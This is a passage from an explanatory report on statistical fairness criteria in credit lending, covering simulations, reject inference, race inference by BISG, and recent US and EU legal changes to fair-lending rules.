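Counting the refused applicants who would have repaid can mislead in the same way. If refusal damages people's finances more than default does, a lender can reduce this count over time by refusing more people, because fewer of them will be able to repay later. An auditor who sees error rates improve over time should also check whether the share of people who would repay has fallen.

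### Who applies again, and how far they have to go

People who are refused loans may also stop applying. *Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) simulated thousands of rounds of lending to 12,000 men and 12,000 women, starting from US income data in which the men were wealthier. Repaid loans made borrowers wealthier, and groups applied more often as they got wealthier or received more loans. The table compares three lenders that learned to anticipate these responses.

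| Lender's aim | Profit (millions) | Final wealth gap |
|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 7.50 | 1,181 |
| Profit, with a penalty for unequal true positive rates | 7.44 | 1,087 |
| Profit, with a penalty for unequal wealth | 4.91 | 47 |

The second lender soon equalised its true positive rates. The penalty then had no effect, and the lender behaved much like the first. Men ended up with four times as many loans per person as women. The share of women receiving a loan in each period peaked at 5% to 7% and then fell to 1.8%. Equal opportunity still held because it covers only applicants.

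The lender penalised for unequal wealth predictably did best on a measure of unequal wealth. The simulation also favours generous lending, because a default leaves the borrower no poorer. Palit and colleagues present their result as the delayed harm that Liu and colleagues described, but that harm came from defaults, which do borrowers no harm in this simulation.

The criteria don't measure how much people who do reapply would have to change to be approved. In *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions*, Fang, Chen and Ansell (2026) define effort as the smallest weighted change in factors such as income, debt and credit score that would get an applicant approved. Using 9,195 US mortgages from 2018, they trained models to satisfy Independence, Separation or a form of Sufficiency. Under all three, rejected women needed more effort than rejected men.

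This experiment doesn't show which criterion leaves the larger gap between men's and women's effort. Men and women in the data defaulted equally often, so an ordinary model already came close to satisfying Independence, and imposing it changed almost nothing. The gap also varied widely across five runs. Fang and colleagues describe their Separation test as comparing error rates among people with a positive outcome, which would make it a test of equal opportunity rather than full Separation. The data contain only loans that lenders had made, so the "rejected" applicants were real borrowers whom the model rated as risky.

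The bell-curve example makes the comparison clearer. Suppose the lender approves everyone it predicts will repay more than 2. The table shows how many more rating points the average refused applicant would need to be approved.

| Criterion | Cutoff, favoured | Cutoff, disadvantaged | Average shortfall, favoured | Average shortfall, disadvantaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.53 | 1.29 |
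| Separation | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.64 | 1.01 |
| Independence | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Independence closes the gap entirely and Separation closes about half of it. Both do so partly by making approval harder for favoured applicants. Independence would not close the gap if ratings were more spread out in one group than in the other.

### What equal opportunity leaves out

Liu et al. and Palit et al. test equal opportunity, which is only half of Separation, and the FICO experiments in Valdrighi et al. test neither. These studies therefore don't show what happens to borrowers when a lender must also approve defaulters at equal rates across groups. This requirement could protect a disadvantaged group from excessive lending, since the lender couldn't approve a larger share of that group's defaulters than of the favoured group's. It could also deprive the disadvantaged group of useful loans.

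Both effects appear in the invented population with four levels of risk. The table uses Liu and colleagues' score changes and assumes that one default loses as much money as four repaid loans earn. It shows how many of every 100 disadvantaged applicants the most profitable rule approves, and how the group's average score changes.

| Rule | Approved, group is half of applicants | Score change | Approved, group is a tenth of applicants | Score change |
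|---|---|---|---|---|
| No criterion | 40 | +21.0 | 40 | +21.0 |
| Equal opportunity | 40 | +21.0 | 70 | +23.3 |
| Separation | 35 | +18.2 | 71 | +22.6 |
| Independence | 40 | +21.0 | 80 | +17.3 |

When the groups are equal in size, none of the criteria helps the disadvantaged group, because the lender complies by making fewer loans. When the disadvantaged group is small, equal opportunity and Separation help it slightly, while Independence leads to so many loans that the group gains less than it would with no criterion.

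Separation also has a predictable effect on the gap between the groups. For a group with base rate b, the average score change is:

75 × b × TPR − 150 × (1 − b) × FPR

Under Separation, only the base rate b differs between the groups, so the group with the higher base rate always gains more. The difference is (75 × TPR + 150 × FPR) times the gap in base rates. When the groups are equal in size, the favoured group gains 25.5 points and the disadvantaged group gains 18.2, so their scores move apart. They move apart faster with no criterion, under which the favoured group gains 42 points.

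Liu and colleagues suggest trying to raise the disadvantaged group's average score directly, while limiting how much profit the lender gives up. In this population, the group's score rises most if the lender approves everyone with at least a 70% chance of repaying. If the groups are the same size, this policy costs the lender a quarter of its maximum profit and raises the group's average score by only 2.3 points.

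### How much a default harms the borrower

All these comparisons depend on the assumed penalty for default. The next table varies that penalty and keeps the gain from repaying at 75 points. The disadvantaged group is a tenth of applicants throughout.

| Points lost by defaulting | No criterion | Equal opportunity | Separation | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | +24.0 | +33.0 | +32.8 | +31.5 |
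| 150 | +21.0 | +23.3 | +22.6 | +17.3 |
| 300 | +15.0 | +3.8 | +2.1 | −11.3 |

If a default lowers a borrower's credit score by 75 points, all three criteria help the group considerably. If it lowers the score by 300 points, all three leave the group worse off than using no criterion, and Independence reduces the group's average score. Liu and colleagues chose their figure of 150 points for a default and did not estimate it from borrowers' records. Valdrighi and colleagues used the same figure and varied only the number of points gained by repaying.

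The FICO data also give a poor estimate of how often a new loan leads to default, because they count a default on any account. At a score of 620, that default rate is 18%, while the rate for new loans is 2%. A loan raises the expected score by 34.5 points at the 18% rate and by 70.5 points at the 2% rate. The lower rate comes from people whom lenders had approved, so it is probably too low for the extra applicants a fairness criterion would add. But some of the people who defaulted on other accounts would have done so without the new loan, and the model wrongly counts their lost points as an effect of the loan. The decline that Liu and colleagues found under Independence may therefore be too large.

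A credit score captures only part of the harm of a default. A borrower who defaults may face collection costs or lose a car or a home, and US law generally allows a missed payment to stay on her credit report for seven years, so one default can affect many later applications. To measure the harm, researchers could follow applicants just above and just below a lender's cutoff, who are nearly alike except that only some got the loan.

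## The data each criterion needs: repayment records and group membership

An auditor who knows a lender's decisions and its applicants' groups can check Independence on the day the lender decides. Checking Separation also requires knowing who repaid. The lender has to wait for that information (18 to 24 months in the 2003 credit-score data), and it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

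### The missing outcomes

The population with two levels of credit rating shows what happens if an auditor leaves out the refused applicants. Suppose the lender approves everyone with a high rating and refuses everyone else. The results for 100 applicants in each group are as follows.

| | Favoured | Disadvantaged |
|---|---|---|
| Approved and repaid | 72 | 36 |
| Approved and defaulted | 8 | 4 |
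| Refused, would have repaid | 11 | 33 |
| Refused, would have defaulted | 9 | 27 |

The lender knows the first two rows, but it cannot tell how the people it refused divide between the last two. Because it has outcomes only for people it approved, its measured true and false positive rates are both 100% in each group. The actual true positive rates are 86.7% and 52.2%, and the actual false positive rates are 47.1% and 12.9%. Any model would pass a test of Separation on these data, however it treats the two groups.

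The records show that 90% of approved borrowers repaid in each group, which meets one of sufficiency's two requirements. The other is that refused applicants would have repaid at the same rate in each group, and Chhun and colleagues point out that checking this usually requires estimates too.

Separation also needs more data than Independence, because it divides each group by outcome. Suppose 500 of a lender's 5,000 applicants are disadvantaged, and 4% of those 500, or 20 people, would default. The lender can use all 500 to measure the group's approval rate to within about four percentage points. But it can use only the 20 defaulters to measure the false positive rate, which could be off by as much as 22 points. Chhun and colleagues therefore recommend that lenders report the smallest gap their test could have detected. They also warn against running many comparisons without adjusting for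 their number. If a lender tests 20 subgroups at the usual 5% level, it has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" gap in a perfectly fair model.

### Reject inference

Credit analysts use the term reject inference for estimating how refused applicants would have repaid. One method fits a model to approved borrowers and applies it to the people the lender refused. Another gives extra weight to approved borrowers who resemble refused ones, such as those who only just qualified. Both assume that approved and refused people with the same recorded features would repay equally often. That is wrong if, for example, loan officers turned people down because of something they noticed but did not record.

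In the example, the lender approved nobody with a low rating, so neither method has repayment records for low-rated people. The lender has to guess how often they would repay, and the guess determines the result.

| Assumed repayment rate among refused applicants | TPR, favoured | TPR, disadvantaged |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 92.3% | 66.7% |
| 55% (the true rate) | 86.7% | 52.2% |
| 90% (the same as approved borrowers) | 80.0% | 40.0% |

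The gap between the groups ranges from 26 to 40 percentage points, although the lender's decisions and records are the same in every row.

Reject inference has a poor record. In 1993, the statisticians David Hand and William Henley argued that lenders cannot rely on it without further information or assumptions about the people they refused. In 2004, Jonathan Crook and John Banasik tested two common methods on data from a lender that had accepted nearly everyone, which let them compare the estimates with real outcomes. They found little or no gain in predictive accuracy.

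Testing for fairness is also difficult because a race-blind model predicts the same repayment rate for low-rated people in both groups, which hides any real difference between them. If the refused disadvantaged applicants would have repaid 70% of the time, the group's true positive rate would be 46%, but the lender would still estimate 52% from a predicted rate of 55%. Such differences are plausible, since Coots and colleagues found that Black and white borrowers with the same recorded finances defaulted at different rates.

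Better evidence has to come from actual loans. A lender can buy credit-bureau records to see whether applicants it refused repaid loans from other lenders, though this leaves out anyone who got no other loan. *Modernizing Fair Lending* (Caro, Gillis and Nelson, 2024) suggests using such data or running low-cost randomised trials, in which a lender approves some applicants it would normally refuse.

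A trial would work in the example but would be expensive. The lender would need to approve about 95 low-rated disadvantaged applicants to estimate their repayment rate to within ten points, which would place the group's true positive rate between 48% and 57%. About 43 of the 95 would default. If one default cancels the profit from four repaid loans, the trial would lose as much as about 120 repaid loans earn, and the lender would need a second trial for the favoured group. Lending only to people just below the cutoff would cost less but would reveal little about those far below it.

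### Bounds instead of guesses

An auditor can also calculate the range of true positive rates that the known figures allow. If all 20 refused applicants in the favoured group would have repaid, the group's rate is 72 out of 92, or 78%. If none would have, it is 100%. For the disadvantaged group, the same calculation gives 37.5% to 100%. The favoured group's rate could therefore be anywhere from 62.5 points higher than the disadvantaged group's to 22 points lower, so the auditor cannot tell which group the lender treats worse.

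This range narrows considerably if we assume that refused applicants would repay equally often in both groups. The favoured group's rate is then between 0 and 41 points higher. But the assumption is doubtful, and the race-blind model also depends on it.

Bounds are more useful for a lender that refuses few people. If it approves 95 of 100 applicants and 90 of those repay, its true positive rate must be at least 90 out of 95, or 94.7%.

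### When the record of defaults is biased

Separation treats the recorded outcome as the truth. Chhun and colleagues warn that enforcing it can perpetuate errors in that record.

Consider the 200 French applicants and the model with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 10% in both groups. Suppose the lender's staff overlook late payments by favoured borrowers but report them for disadvantaged ones. As a result, the records list ten of the 50 disadvantaged repayers as defaulters, nine of whom the model had approved. (The tenth is a refused applicant whose outcome the lender estimated from the same faulty records.)

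The disadvantaged group now appears to have 40 repayers, of whom the model approved 36, so the measured true positive rate is still 90%. It also appears to have 60 defaulters, of whom the model approved 14, so the measured false positive rate is 23%, although nine of those 14 actually repaid. A model that satisfies Separation therefore seems too generous to disadvantaged defaulters. If the lender responds by approving fewer disadvantaged people, it will penalise the group for the bias of the lender's staff.

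A lender's own prices can also affect the outcome without any error in the records. In the loan graph, people repay more often at a low interest rate, and half of each group gets one. Suppose the lender instead gives the low rate to every favoured borrower and the high rate to every disadvantaged one. The base rates become:

Favoured: 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%

Disadvantaged: 0.4 × 85% + 0.6 × 40% = 58%

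The gap grows from 14 points to 32. Separation permits any difference in approval rates that comes from a difference in base rates. Because the lender's own prices caused defaults, it could now approve even fewer disadvantaged applicants and still comply.

Independence avoids both problems because it ignores repayment. For the same reason, an auditor who checks only Independence will not notice either of them.

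### Thinner credit files

Accurate records can still contain less information about one group than another. Caro and colleagues report that US credit files contain less data on racial and ethnic minorities, partly because past exclusion from credit left them with shorter histories. They cite research by Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson, who found that credit scores predict default less reliably for minority applicants, mainly because their files contain less data. Blattner and Nelson estimate that equally precise scores would cut the gap in mortgage approval rates by about half.

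Equal approval rates can hide this problem. In the next example, both groups have the same base rate, with 60 repayers and 40 defaulters in each.

| Group | Repayers approved | Defaulters approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favoured | 54 of 60 | 4 of 40 | 58% |
| Disadvantaged, thin files | 42 of 60 | 16 of 40 | 58% |
| Disadvantaged, better data | 48 of 60 | 6 of 40 | 54% |

With thin files, the lender satisfies Independence but refuses three times as many disadvantaged repayers as favoured ones. Better data let it approve six more disadvantaged repayers and ten fewer defaulters. But the groups' approval rates then differ by four percentage points, which violates Independence.

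Caro and colleagues call this kind of inequality "differential validity" and measure it by the gap in approval rates among repayers, which equal opportunity forbids. They simulated a lender choosing among 81 possible new data sources, comparable to utility payments or bank-account records. Many of the sources widened the gap in overall approval rates but narrowed the gap among repayers. They propose that regulators decide how much weight to give each gap, so that a lender can tell in advance whether a new model is acceptable. Because the data are simulated, the study shows that a source can narrow one gap while widening the other, but not how often real sources do so.

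### Inferring race from names and addresses

Both criteria require each applicant's group for testing, and usually for compliance as well, because the lender has to adjust its predictions by group. US mortgage lenders have this information, since the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires them to collect and report applicants' race. For other loans, the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, known as Regulation B, generally forbids lenders to ask about race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. It makes exceptions for purposes such as testing their own compliance. (Caro and colleagues write in one passage that lenders have been able to collect most of these data voluntarily since 1999, but the ban they quote later contradicts this.)

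Lenders and regulators therefore estimate race, most often with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It starts from the racial make-up of people with the applicant's surname and updates it using the applicant's address:

P(race | surname, address) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(address | race)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". Suppose half the people with an applicant's surname belong to the disadvantaged group and half to the favoured group, and she lives in an area that is home to 3% of the disadvantaged group and 1% of the favoured group. The odds are then three to one that she belongs to the disadvantaged group, a probability of 75%. The formula assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race.

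The effect of mistakes depends on who gets misclassified. The table again uses the lender that approves everyone with a high rating. In the second column, the method assigns a random 20% of each group to the other. In the third, it classifies every favoured applicant correctly but misclassifies 40% of disadvantaged applicants with high ratings and 10% of those with low ratings. This could happen if people with high ratings more often live in areas where most residents are favoured. The figures are gaps between the groups, in percentage points.

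| Gap in approval rates | True groups | Random errors | Errors linked to rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among everyone (Independence) | 40 | 24 | 48 |
| Among repayers (Separation) | 35 | 21 | 44 |
| Among defaulters (Separation) | 34 | 19 | 36 |

Random errors mix the groups and make every gap look smaller. Errors linked to the rating make the gaps look larger here, because the people still classed as disadvantaged mostly have low ratings. An auditor who does not know which kind of error the method makes cannot tell whether a measured gap is too large or too small.

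Auditors can use the probabilities as weights instead of assigning each person to one group, so that the applicant above counts as three-quarters of a member of the disadvantaged group. This gives the right answer only if race is unrelated to approval among people with the same name and address. Caro and colleagues cite a study by Cory McCartan and others that found the two are often still related, which can make estimated disparities too small.

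The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer lending, and other agencies have repeatedly used BISG in enforcement and supervision. In 2015, Republican staff of a House of Representatives committee criticised the bureau's use of it in car lending as prone to significant error. An audit of Separation is even more prone to error than an audit of approval rates, because the auditor must estimate both every applicant's race and whether the applicants the lender refused would have repaid.

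### US law on using race

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers business as well as consumer credit. The National Consumer Law Center's summary, *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, lists the characteristics the Act protects: race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age, receipt of public assistance and the exercise of certain consumer rights.

Age is the only one of these characteristics that a credit-scoring system may use as a variable, and the system may not count old age against an applicant. A US lender therefore cannot lawfully set separate cutoffs by race or rate applicants relative to others of the same race. Caro and colleagues quote a joint statement in which federal agencies say that a lender breaks the law by applying different standards on a protected basis "regardless of its motivation".

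The law is less clear on whether a lender may use race to build a model that does not use race to make decisions. Caro and colleagues describe two views. The first is that this is lawful as long as the finished model is race-blind. The second is that the developers must not use race at all, but a separate team may measure the disparities of several finished models and pick the model with the smallest disparities. The consultant Richard Pace argues that even choosing a model this way could be unlawful, because race determines the choice.

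### The 2026 rewrite of Regulation B

Until 2026, Regulation B also recognised disparate impact, which it called the "effects test". A lender could be liable for a neutral policy that disproportionately harmed a protected group. Caro and colleagues describe the three steps of such a case. The plaintiff showed a disparity, the lender showed a legitimate business need for the policy, and the plaintiff could still win by showing that a less discriminatory policy would serve the same need.

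Lenders usually measured the disparity by dividing the protected group's approval rate by the comparison group's. This ratio measures departures from Independence, which the law did not require, because a lender could justify unequal rates. Caro and colleagues argue that the Act's purpose is closer to equal opportunity, since Congress wanted credit to be "equally available to all credit-worthy customers". The wording supports their argument, but regulators and courts focused on approval rates and prices.

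An executive order of April 2025 (Chhun and colleagues date it to August) told federal agencies to avoid using disparate-impact liability as far as possible. A year later, the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) removed the effects test on the ground that the Act does not authorise it. Neutral criteria are now lawful unless they work as proxies that a lender designed or applied with intent to advantage or disadvantage people because of a protected characteristic.

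As worded, the rule appears to forbid a lender from docking points for hair type 1 to equalise the groups' average predictions, because the lender would be using hair colour as a proxy in order to help one group. Oddly, the rule appears to allow a lender to favour applicants with hair type 1 only because they repay more often, since that lender isn't using hair colour to help one group, even though it is relying on a spurious feature that widens the gap between the groups.

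The rule also restricts special-purpose credit programmes, which lenders offer to people who have trouble getting ordinary credit. Previously, a for-profit lender with a written plan could limit such a programme to members of a protected group who would probably be refused credit or offered worse terms. For-profit lenders may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible. If they use another protected characteristic, such as religion, they need evidence for each participant that, without the programme, that characteristic would prevent the person from getting the credit.

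Regulators have also withdrawn their earlier encouragement of these programmes. The bureau is dropping a 2020 advisory on how to design them (Law360, *CFPB Scraps 'Outdated' Credit Access Program Guidelines*). In August 2026, seven federal agencies rescinded 2022 guidance that had encouraged lenders to offer them (Volkova, 2026, *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance*). The programmes gave for-profit lenders a lawful way to take race into account, though they implemented neither fairness criterion.

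### Challenges to the rule

The rule was due to take effect on July 21, 2026, according to *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, which considers it unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's reading of the Act. On October 29, the National Urban League and an association of community developers sued in a federal court in Massachusetts. They are challenging the changes on disparate impact and special-purpose programmes, and a third that narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). This is the second suit against the rule, according to the headline of Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

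The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Act allows disparate-impact claims. The CFPB argues that the Act does not, because it lacks the language about effects that the court has relied on in other statutes. The older regulation rested on the Act's legislative history, including a 1976 Senate report stating that courts and agencies were free to consider the effects of a lender's practices. The court ruled in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, does allow disparate-impact claims.

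Federal enforcement has largely stopped in the meantime. Berry (2026) reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August 2026. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, had already dropped the concept.

States have their own laws, and the bureau's rule interprets only the federal Act. In July 2025, the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle a case that the Massachusetts attorney general brought partly under state consumer-protection law. The attorney general alleged that Earnest's model disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants by using the average default rate at an applicant's college. In December 2025, New Jersey adopted detailed rules on disparate impact, including in lending, under its discrimination law. A national lender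 may therefore still need to compare approval rates by race, even though federal credit regulators no longer ask it to.

The federal credit rules now most resemble fairness through unawareness, because they restrict a model's inputs and require neither Independence nor Separation. State disparate-impact law resembles the older federal approach, under which lenders had to justify unequal approval rates.

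### The four-fifths rule

The 80% legal threshold often mentioned in discussions of Independence comes from the federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which concern hiring. Under these guidelines, agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. Lenders have used this threshold too, but neither the Equal Credit Opportunity Act nor Regulation B contains it.

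Some papers on credit scoring present the four-fifths rule as lending law. Chhun and colleagues correctly trace the rule to employment, but later write that US regulation traditionally required demographic parity, which is Independence. The employment guidelines themselves treat the ratio only as evidence of adverse impact. Chhun and colleagues also say the threshold means that men may not receive over 20% more loans than women. The rule compares rates, not numbers of loans, and allows the higher rate to be up to 25% above the lower one.

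The ratio of approval rates doesn't reliably show whether a model satisfies Separation. In the French example, the model that satisfies Separation approves 74% of one group and 50% of the other, a ratio of 0.68, so it fails the four-fifths test. The test can also miss large differences when a lender approves nearly everyone. If the lender approves 98% of one group and 92% of the other, the ratio is 0.94, yet the second group's refusal rate is four times as high.

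### European law

The European Union's AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect financial fraud. Article 10 requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. It does not specify a fairness criterion or a maximum gap between groups. European standards bodies are working on more detailed requirements, but they are behind schedule and unlikely to address lending specifically.

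The Act came into force in August 2024, and its original text applied these duties from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. When lenders must comply depends on the final text of those amendments.

European lenders also need permission to hold data on group membership. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, treats data on race, religion and health as sensitive and generally forbids processing it without explicit consent or another specific exemption. Age and sex are ordinary personal data, although discrimination law protects both. The French banks and insurers that took part in the ACPR's workshops mostly collected only sex, age and place of residence, so they could test either criterion for men and women but not for ethnic groups.

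Article 10(5) of the AI Act permits the use of sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but only if nothing else would work. The provider must restrict access to the data, keep them from others and delete them once it no longer needs them. In July 2026, Chhun and colleagues described this provision as still under discussion in the Digital Omnibus.

They conclude that French and EU law do not appear to require Independence anywhere in finance. The best-known case, the EU Court of Justice's 2011 *Test-Achats* ruling, led to a ban on using sex to set insurance premiums. But insurers may still use justified risk factors that correlate with sex, so men and women can pay different premiums on average. Like the current US credit rules, the ban restricts inputs and not results. The wider European ban on indirect discrimination is closer to disparate impact, because it covers neutral practices that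 put a protected group at a particular disadvantage without objective justification.

Two strands of European law correspond loosely to the two error rates in Separation. Consumer-credit rules are meant mainly to prevent loans that people cannot repay (false positives), while the AI Act's treatment of exclusion relates to refusing people who would have repaid (false negatives). Neither requires equal error rates across groups.

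Chhun and colleagues suggest using Separation or sufficiency, not Independence, if risk differs substantially between groups. They acknowledge that Separation generally leads to different cutoffs for different groups, which may raise legal or ethical questions, but they don't state whether a lender may use such cutoffs. Separate cutoffs are easiest to defend for age, because the law often accepts differences in treatment based on age when it bears on risk. They would be much harder to defend for men and women, because EU law in principle prohibits direct differences in treatment by sex.
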